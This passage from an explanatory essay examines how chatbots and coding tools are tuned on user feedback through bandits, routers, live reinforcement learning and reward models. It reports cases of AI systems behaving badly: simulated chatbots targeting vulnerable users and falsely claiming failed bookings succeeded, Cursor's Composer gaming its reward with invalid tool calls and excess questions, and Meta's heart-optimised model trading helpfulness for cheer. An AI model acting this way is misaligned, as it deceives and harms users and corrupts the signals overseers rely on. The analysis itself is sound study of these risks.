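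Learning what works in each context takes more feedback. If telling two prompts apart takes 1.5 million ratings, doing it separately in 1,000 equally common contexts takes 1.5 billion. A service with a million ratings a day would need four years to collect that many, and one with a billion a day would need a day and a half. The number of separate selections a company can make therefore grows roughly in proportion to its feedback, whereas in a single comparison between A and B, extra ratings soon stop mattering.

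Learning what works takes the most traffic in rare contexts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Only 0.6% of requests there involve SQL, a database language. A stable ranking of models for SQL takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL requests, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total. A ranking for one SQL operation would take even more.

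A system can reduce this cost by sharing what it learns between similar contexts. A common method, LinUCB, describes each request by a list of numbers and fits a formula for each option that predicts the reward from them. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the option with the highest total, so it tries options it knows little about. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, analyze a version that chooses among language models and tries again if the user isn't satisfied. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows no faster than

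√(K × d × T × H)

where K is the number of models, d the number of features describing a request, T the number of requests and H the maximum number of tries per request. Dividing by T shows that keeping the average loss per request constant takes feedback in proportion to K × d. Features now play the part that separate contexts played before. Poon and colleagues tested the algorithm on benchmarks, not on live users.

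With too little feedback, tailoring can do worse than treating everyone alike. In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained LinUCB to choose among ten language models using 424 features per request. They replayed 5,000 benchmark questions, and LinUCB received only the chosen model's result for each, which left about 500 results per model. It scored 69.8 on a measure combining accuracy and cost, while always using DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3. Starting from questions on which every model's result was known raised LinUCB's score to 72.1, compared with 80.7 for a perfect chooser.

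Many of the choices were also close to arbitrary. When Bao and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the system picked a different model 16.7% of the time. Defaulting to the generally stronger model in near-ties cut this to 2.4% and lowered performance by less than one point. A policy can therefore hold thousands of bits even though many of them record differences that hardly matter to anyone.

### Routers trained on live feedback

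A clear commercial use of this idea is a router, which picks the language model that answers each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI did not say whether the router used a bandit algorithm, but like one, it used people's reactions to direct traffic.

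OpenAI also used the router for a purpose other than following user preferences. In October 2025, its *Model Release Notes* reported that it had been sending reasoning models parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress. A company can override what users reward in contexts it considers sensitive, provided it recognizes them.

The router's role in ChatGPT has since shrunk. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By October 2026, the default model depended largely on the user's plan, with GPT-6 Sol for most paying customers and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list both). OpenAI still adjusts settings within a model based on users' preferences. In January 2026, it shortened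 the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. Users who notice a delay at once may never notice an error that more thinking would have prevented.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs a router that learns more directly from approval. Cursor trained it on more than 600,000 live requests with user satisfaction as the reward, then A/B tested it on millions. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov report that the router launched on July 22, 2026, and has continued to learn from production traffic. They also report that users are more satisfied with one of its settings than with Anthropic's Fable model, at 68% lower cost. Cursor needed fewer requests than the two-prompt example, presumably because whole models differ by much more than 0.1 points on many tasks.

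Frick and colleagues used people's votes on Chatbot Arena to train a router, which chooses a model to answer each prompt. They replaced a language model's output layer with one that scores every competing model on a given prompt. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. These predictions kept improving as the training data grew, up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. In a live test in January 2025, the router finished 25 points above the previous leader, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons.

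That advantage is modest, and later results were smaller in some areas. Arena, the company that now runs the site, built its router Max on more than 5 million votes. On questions about images, Max sent 62% of prompts to a single model. Arena attributes a 12-point gain, equivalent to about a 52% win rate, to the other 38%. Max still finished only 3 points ahead of the best single model, but it answered more than 20 seconds sooner.

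Some of these routers learn in batches from stored votes or requests, and the makers of the others don't explain how often theirs update, so they aren't clear examples of a bandit that adjusts after every reaction. The *Adaptive Router* from LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to many models, comes closer. The router, still in beta, tracks which model does best on each type of request, such as code or writing, and shifts requests toward the models that best balance quality against cost.

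Some routers don't learn from users' approval. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that the company trains the router in its coding assistant Copilot on pairs of quality-scored answers, one from a weaker model and one from a stronger model. More users would give such a router more varied requests to learn from, but wouldn't by themselves make it favor what users like.

There is much less live evidence for bandits that choose prompts or response styles. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) surveys research methods that treat prompt variants as options and tailor them to a user's history, but it doesn't report on their use in large chatbots. Benchmark results may also not carry over to live use. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform where people compare routers by voting on their answers, found early signs that users don't always prefer routers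 whose designs look strong on paper. It had only 109 votes at the time, far too few to rank the routers.

### Learning to target a small group

A language model can learn to treat users differently even if no engineer has defined the groups. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early set of simulations. The feedback changed the model's weights, as in retraining on live data, but the resulting policy depended on the user, as in a contextual bandit.

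The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these conversations with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. They had the new version talk to more simulated users and repeated the process.

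The conversations covered four situations. In one, people asked for help with a problem such as gambling or drinking and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged the habit. In another, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The other two situations, advice about risky choices and questions about politics, also produced manipulative or sycophantic answers.

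At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to recognize those users from background notes and encouraged them, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

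A simple calculation shows why choosing separately for each user matters here. Suppose encouragement raises the thumbs-up rate by 20 points among the vulnerable 2% of users and lowers it by 10 points among the rest. A version that encourages everyone lowers the average rate by 9.4 points and would fail an A/B test. Encouraging only the 2% raises the average by 0.4 points, so that version would pass if the test were large enough to detect the gain.

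The targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior in therapy-like conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them.

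With more feedback, a company can tailor its chatbot to smaller groups, whether or not it means to. If 5,000 reactions from a group were enough to learn what it rewards, a service would need 250,000 reactions across all users to learn this for a group that makes up 2% of them, and 5 million for one that makes up 0.1%. A small service might get too few reactions from its most vulnerable users to learn what they reward.

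### Whether simulated users exaggerate the effect

The simulation made manipulation easier to learn. The researchers instructed the simulator to have vulnerable users reward harmful encouragement, and those users' background notes hinted that they were gullible. In the advice conversations, people who took the risky option always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The users also couldn't complain to a journalist or delete their accounts.

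The notes did not matter much. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only visible difference between the groups was their favorite color, yet the chatbot learned to target the right group even faster. The researchers suggest that describing users as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful with them at first. In another version, the opening messages and notes were identical, so the chatbot had to identify vulnerable users from the conversation itself. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Because its targeting was poor, it also harmed people who had never rewarded that behavior.

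The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that better training methods would make manipulation more effective, because their own method explored new behavior only by chance.

Research with real people supports part of what the simulation assumed. People rated flattery more highly both in the experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues and in Meta's thumbs-up data. But neither result involves a chatbot singling out vulnerable users, and approving of flattery is very different from approving of encouragement to steal.

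The simulated ratings were also much cleaner than real ones. The simulator scored every conversation, whereas real users often don't click at all and may click for reasons unrelated to the advice. A large chatbot can have enough conversations to make up for this. If one in a hundred gets a click, the company needs a hundred times as many conversations to collect the same number of clicks. But having more users doesn't raise the share who reward harmful encouragement, and Williams and colleagues chose that share rather than measuring it.

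## Retraining on interaction logs

Retraining adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make well-received behavior more likely. The next version may do things that no earlier version did, whereas an A/B test or a bandit can only select among options that already exist.

### Signals from ordinary use

Users often ignore rating buttons, but what they do next can show whether an answer helped. For example, a programmer might accept a suggested edit and leave it in the code. Someone chatting with a fictional character might press "retry" or keep talking for another hour. A person who asked for a short email might respond to the draft with "no, shorter." Software can log each of these actions and convert it into a number for training without asking the user anything.

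The same reaction can mean opposite things in different products. Someone who stops writing to a companion chatbot may be bored, but someone who stops after asking how to reset a router has probably fixed the problem.

When users complain in words, they also say what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on such messages without ratings. The method compares the model's original behavior with what it would have done if it had been given the user's next message, and trains it toward the second. If a user responds to a long draft with "no, shorter," the model becomes less likely to write a long draft the next time someone makes a similar request. Training on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, improved the model's scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction following.

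*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines users' complaints in WildChat and a similar collection. Using the content of those complaints, and not only the fact that users complained, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### The policy gradient

Policy gradients are a common way to turn rewards into new behavior. The "policy" is the model, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The model acts with some randomness, so it tries different actions, and each one receives a reward based on the user's reaction. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

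gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of ln π(action | situation) ]

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the model takes the action in that situation. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights that raises this probability fastest. Each reaction contributes this gradient multiplied by the reward, which sets the contribution's size and sign, and the update follows the average. Without the logarithm, common actions would gain probability simply because they appear more often in the data.

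The average has to cover actions by the model being trained, and data from those actions is called on-policy data. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model. A company can correct for small differences, but the corrections become unreliable as the model changes further. To get new on-policy data, the company has to release the updated model to users.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on the suggestions that people accept and reject.

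Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. It could have used a separate filter, like the one GitHub's Copilot had in 2022. That filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to suggest nothing when a suggestion would probably fail.

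In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by making suggestions above that threshold and staying silent below it. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The model learns when to suggest from these rewards, without being told how likely acceptance is. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

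If the model shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability q, and users accept it at rate p, the policy gradient's average push on the log-odds of showing it is q × (1 − q) × (p − 0.25). The model therefore learns to show the suggestion more often if p is above 25% and less often if p is below that. The push is close to zero when q is near zero, because the model rarely shows the suggestion and so gets few reactions to it.

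The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so with the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This is still useful, since programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions.

But a higher accept rate alone is weak evidence of a better model. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about a rival editor's autocomplete, points out that a company can raise the rate just by suggesting less often, until it has a "Captain Obvious" model that appears once an hour. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code each one contributed.

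Suggestion length can also distort acceptance rates. The original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favor many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) found evidence of this bias in Copilot's usage data, where the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance often covered only the first few lines of the solution. GitHub therefore added a measure of how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then made its suggestions too long by padding them with comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

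### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it on live use. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

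Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests on users who let the editor pick their model. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Response time also fell by 10.3%, which may have pleased users by itself, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from better edits.

Composer gains most of its ability before it is trained on live feedback. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions, with rewards based on criteria such as whether the code is correct. Live feedback adjusts this already capable model and adds the person directing the work, who is hard to simulate.

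### How more users lead to more updates

The company learns very little from a single reaction. Suppose programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time. Under Tab's simplified reward, showing it earns 0.75 if they accept and −0.25 if they don't, which averages 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.46, nine times the average. With a batch of 100 reactions, the typical error is 0.046, and the update would go in the wrong direction about 14% of the time. With 10,000 reactions, the error is 0.0046, and the update would practically never go in the wrong direction. The error falls with the square root of the batch size, as it does in an A/B test.

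People use a real model in a huge variety of situations, so it needs much larger batches. Suppose a usable batch is a million reactions, and training, checking and releasing each new version takes another two hours.

| Reactions per day | Time to fill a batch | Updates per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 days | 4 |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 36 |
| 1 million | 1 day | 337 |
| 10 million | 2.4 hours | 1,990 |
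| 100 million | 14 minutes | 3,910 |

When a small service gets ten times as many users, it can make about ten times as many updates. As a service grows, the two fixed hours take up most of the time between updates, and they limit the total to 4,380 a year. A company can run many A/B tests at once, but it has to make these updates one after another because each requires user reactions to the version produced by the last. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new Tab model and collect the data for the next step, and some of that delay would remain however many users it had.

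Slow reactions lengthen the cycle further. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect responses to take longer as agents work alone for hours, although the feedback should become more informative because users will judge a finished result. A company that waited 30 days to see whether users stayed could complete at most about 12 updates a year, so retraining favors quick signals, just as a bandit does.

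Once fixed delays take up most of the time between updates, a company can use extra reactions to make its batches larger. Larger batches help because noise limits how far the company can safely move the weights in one update. In a standard approximation, the improvement per update is the largest possible improvement divided by 1 + B₀/B, where B is the batch size and B₀ is the batch size at which the noise in the update is as large as the signal. If B₀ is a million, a batch of a million achieves 50% of the possible improvement, a batch of 10 million 91%, and a batch of 100 million 99%.

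Many small updates can also add up to a large change in the direction users reward, even if each update is mostly noise. Suppose users' preferences stay the same, and each update moves the model 0.01 standard deviations in a direction they consistently reward and 0.05 in a random one. The consistent movement grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random steps partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 updates, the consistent movement is 1.0 standard deviation and the random movement is about 0.5. After 400, they are 4.0 and about 1.0.

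### Composer's two reward hacks

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In live training, a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions or turns them into rewards.

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending requests known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call removes the example from the data and so avoids any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

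The other hack was harder to tell apart from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never penalized Composer for asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. They don't explain how they found the broken tool calls.

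In both cases, Composer had learned to avoid a bad score by doing nothing useful. Tab's simplified reward allows something similar by design, since showing no suggestion earns zero. This does little harm in autocomplete, where the programmer can keep typing, but when someone asks an agent to fix a bug and it does nothing useful, the bug remains.

### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want to get something done, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is by definition better.

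That condition did not hold in either hack, because Composer could protect its score by doing less of what people had asked for. Monitoring revealed the excess of clarifying questions, and a company can also monitor a model in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two other hacks, both in artificial training tasks. In one, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools, without relying on user complaints.

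The argument is stronger when users can see that something went wrong. A programmer whose program no longer starts after an edit will undo the edit or complain. But an edit with a security flaw that nobody notices may stay in the code for years, and a model rewarded for lasting edits would be rewarded for that one too.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when users can't see the outcome. A small language model worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model that read the simulated users' reactions. On customer service tasks, the customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

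The customers were simulated and the models were tiny, so the 80% isn't an estimate for commercial products. But adding more users of the same kind would not fix the problem, because they would thank the agent for the same failures. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to claim success for failed bookings, and its users couldn't see the error either.

### Chai Research and the length of conversations

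People often use companion chatbots without a task that could visibly fail. Chai Research runs an app where millions of people a day chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early public experiment on the app with training on engagement, which aimed to make people chat longer and come back more often.

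The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels and other literature. The researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2, on logs from the app to score possible replies. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept chatting afterward, and another did so if the user didn't press "retry." The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Training on the logs changed only the scoring model, not the chatbot's weights.

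Irvine and colleagues tested a chatbot with each of three scoring models and without one, giving each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. They measured changes relative to the version without scoring.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
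| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

A company that chose among the three models by conversation length after one day would have picked the one that raised retention least. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so this difference in retention is unlikely to be due to chance.

More training data made the scoring model more effective. Each row of data was one chatbot reply with the conversation before it. As the data grew from 62,000 rows to 24 million, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% with the full dataset. Making the scoring model ten times larger added only 5 points. The chatbot chose among four replies throughout, so the gain from more data came from better predictions of what kept people chatting.

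Going from 4 replies to 8 lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. For normally distributed scores, these steps increase the expected gain by 0.39 and 0.74 standard deviations, so conversation length grew roughly in line with the optimization pressure. Chai kept using 4 because writing more replies costs more and can take longer. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

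These results don't show that users benefited. Longer conversations may mean that people enjoyed themselves or that they found it hard to stop, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two. Higher engagement also doesn't require a more capable model. In a follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly picked one of three small models to write each reply. The mixture had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5.

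### When a model shapes its own training data

Chai's researchers planned to go further by alternately retraining the chatbot and the scoring model on the latest conversations. In a loop like this, each model learns from people's reactions to the previous one.

Juan Perdomo and co-authors developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if using it changes the thing it predicts. A model θ produces data with a distribution D(θ), and each round of retraining finds the model that does best on the data from the last one:

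next model = the model with the lowest average error on D(current model)

Suppose new users of a chatbot would like 10% of its answers to contain praise. As they get used to praise, each percentage point they receive raises the level they like by half a point. The chatbot starts out never praising, and the company repeatedly retrains it on interaction logs to match what users currently like. The share of answers with praise rises to 10%, then 15%, then 17.5%, and approaches 20%. At 20%, users get exactly the amount they like, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and co-authors call this a stable point.

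They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If each point of praise raised the level users like by a full point or more, the share would instead keep rising until it hit a limit. A stable point also isn't necessarily the best outcome, even by the company's own measure, because retraining never evaluates a very different model on the data that model would have produced.

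More users wouldn't move the stable point in this example, but more frequent updates could get the chatbot to 20% sooner. That would happen only if people's habits kept up, and they probably take longer than five hours to change.

A model also affects which data are missing from its logs. If Tab almost stops showing a certain kind of suggestion, the logs will contain almost no reactions to it, and retraining may not reflect that programmers would now accept it. More traffic helps, because at Tab's volume even a suggestion shown once in a million requests would appear 400 times a day.

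Mistakes can also compound. In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, one version of the judge that read users' reactions wrongly counted polite remarks from users who had given up as signs of success. Three of the five models trained on its choices collapsed after learning from such failures on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with final performance. A more careful judge kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Those models then slowly declined because they had too few training examples, although the examples stayed clean.

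*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and co-authors, examines a related danger. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system causes. For example, if a company scores a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve its score by driving away readers with unusual tastes. Training that rewards only the next click may never lead it to do this. But in the paper's toy environments, adding an outer loop that repeatedly copied the most successful learners sometimes produced systems that raised their scores by changing their inputs.

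An A/B test could act as such an outer loop. Even if a company trains every version only on immediate reactions, comparing the versions on a month of retention favors any that happened to make users more dependent. Krueger and co-authors suggested regularly swapping learners between environments, so that no learner benefits from the changes it caused. A chatbot company could do this by moving users between versions during the test, but that would also make it harder to credit a version for teaching people something useful.

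## Ratings turned into reward models

Cursor has to release each new version of Tab to learn how programmers react to it. A company with a reward model can avoid most of that wait by training its chatbot on predicted ratings of responses that no user ever sees.

Most reward models learn from paid annotators, who compare responses according to written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta built one from the reactions of people using Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. They argue that annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users.

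### From a tap to a score

Someone who likes a Meta AI response can hold a finger on it and pick a heart. People do this for about 0.1% of messages. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label, which was 1 if the response got a heart and 0 if it didn't.

The training set had a million examples. In a random sample, only about 1,000 responses would have hearts, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart." The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 examples. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A chatbot that answers 10,000 messages a day would need 27 years, while one that answers 100 million a day would need one day.

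Oversampling hearts multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so a response with a real chance of 0.1% gets a predicted chance of 10%. This doesn't affect selection, which depends only on how the responses rank, because the odds rise by the same factor for every response.

The reward model started out as a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that estimates the probability p that a response gets a heart. Training minimizes the average of this loss:

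loss = −ln p if the response got a heart, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Confident mistakes produce a large loss. If a response got a heart, the loss is 4.6 for a prediction of 1% and 0.7 for a prediction of 50%. The average loss is lowest when p matches the share of similar responses that got hearts.

Meta's reward model for helpfulness learns from annotators' comparisons instead. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

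P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. A comparison is more informative than a heart because both responses answer the same prompt. A heart may have more to do with the user's mood or an earlier part of the conversation than with the response itself.

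Han and colleagues randomly discarded one response from each pair in a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons, then trained a reward model on the remaining responses, each labeled only as good or bad. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a model trained on the full comparisons, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. A company with many users can therefore make up for much of the information lost when users rate a single response instead of comparing two. But the labels in this experiment came from annotators who judged every pair, whereas users choose when to rate.

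Given one response that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the finished reward model ranked the first higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on a separate reward for safety.

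### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to collect, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts people sent on the first day.

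This is weak evidence that earning more hearts makes people stay. People who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Ten points is also a very large difference for a reaction people give to one message in a thousand. In Meta's later live test, the largest increase was 0.028 points. If the analysis counted hearts per message, an increase of that size would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of staying. The researchers did not report how the test affected retention.

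The reward model was much better at predicting hearts. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation is probably between 0.80 and 0.99. Before any user saw a new version, Meta could therefore estimate whether it would earn more hearts.

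The researchers recommend using the score to decide which versions to release, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the score mainly captures positive tone. Meta also hadn't trained any of the ten versions to raise the heart score. Once a company does that, the score could stop predicting hearts, as in extremal Goodhart.

### Three weights, one dataset

For the next experiment, Meta started from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step, and took one to two days on 256 high-end chips. A penalty on KL divergence kept the model's outputs from moving too far from those of the starting model.

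Scoring responses with live users would have been impractical. The usual sample-size rule for A/B tests requires showing each response about 24,000 times to distinguish one with a 0.1% chance of getting a heart from one with a 0.2% chance.

Meta used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. It gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. It then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

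| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Unsafe responses in safety tests | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 used the same reward model, trained on the same hearts. The developers changed only the weight, and the gain in hearts nearly tripled. Meta needed a large user base to train the reward model, but after that it could increase the optimization pressure without collecting more feedback. A smaller company that had collected 100,000 hearts over a longer period could have applied as much pressure.

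The heart rate rose from roughly 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase was about 1% to 19% at a weight of 0.1, and 19% to 37% at a weight of 0.3. The researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, which is within those intervals, so the score still predicted real hearts reasonably well after this much optimization. The damage appeared in the other columns of the table.

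Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between scores matter in a Bradley–Terry model. If the table shows raw scores, the drop of 0.25 at the higher weight means an annotator would prefer the baseline's typical answer about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, the figure would be 52%. The share of unsafe responses also rose by more than a percentage point at both weights.

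The most obvious change was that responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too much, with closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" At the higher weight it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, such as when a user typed gibberish. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. This is causal Goodhart, because adding a goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant, even though pleasant conversations may end with one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

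The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase. If they still received twice as many hearts as other responses, using them in another 2.1% of responses would raise total hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. A company could easily spot and remove the goodbyes, but would find it much harder to judge whether the extra cheerfulness was good for users.

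Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit such behavior, and the version with a weight of 0.1 showed no repetitive goodbyes. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when a response scores highly on helpfulness, so that the chatbot couldn't earn hearts at the expense of helpfulness.

Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the AI characters, were more cautious. They trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. They used only the thumbs-up and continuation models, and only to help select training examples.

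After the twelfth version failed, that team also began to limit the pressure directly. The reward model had rated this version's answers higher unusually often on user traffic, but on conversations from internal testers it rated them above the previous version's only 43.7% of the time. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. A company can apply such a limit regardless of how many users it has.

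### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of user ratings contributing to a bad release. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

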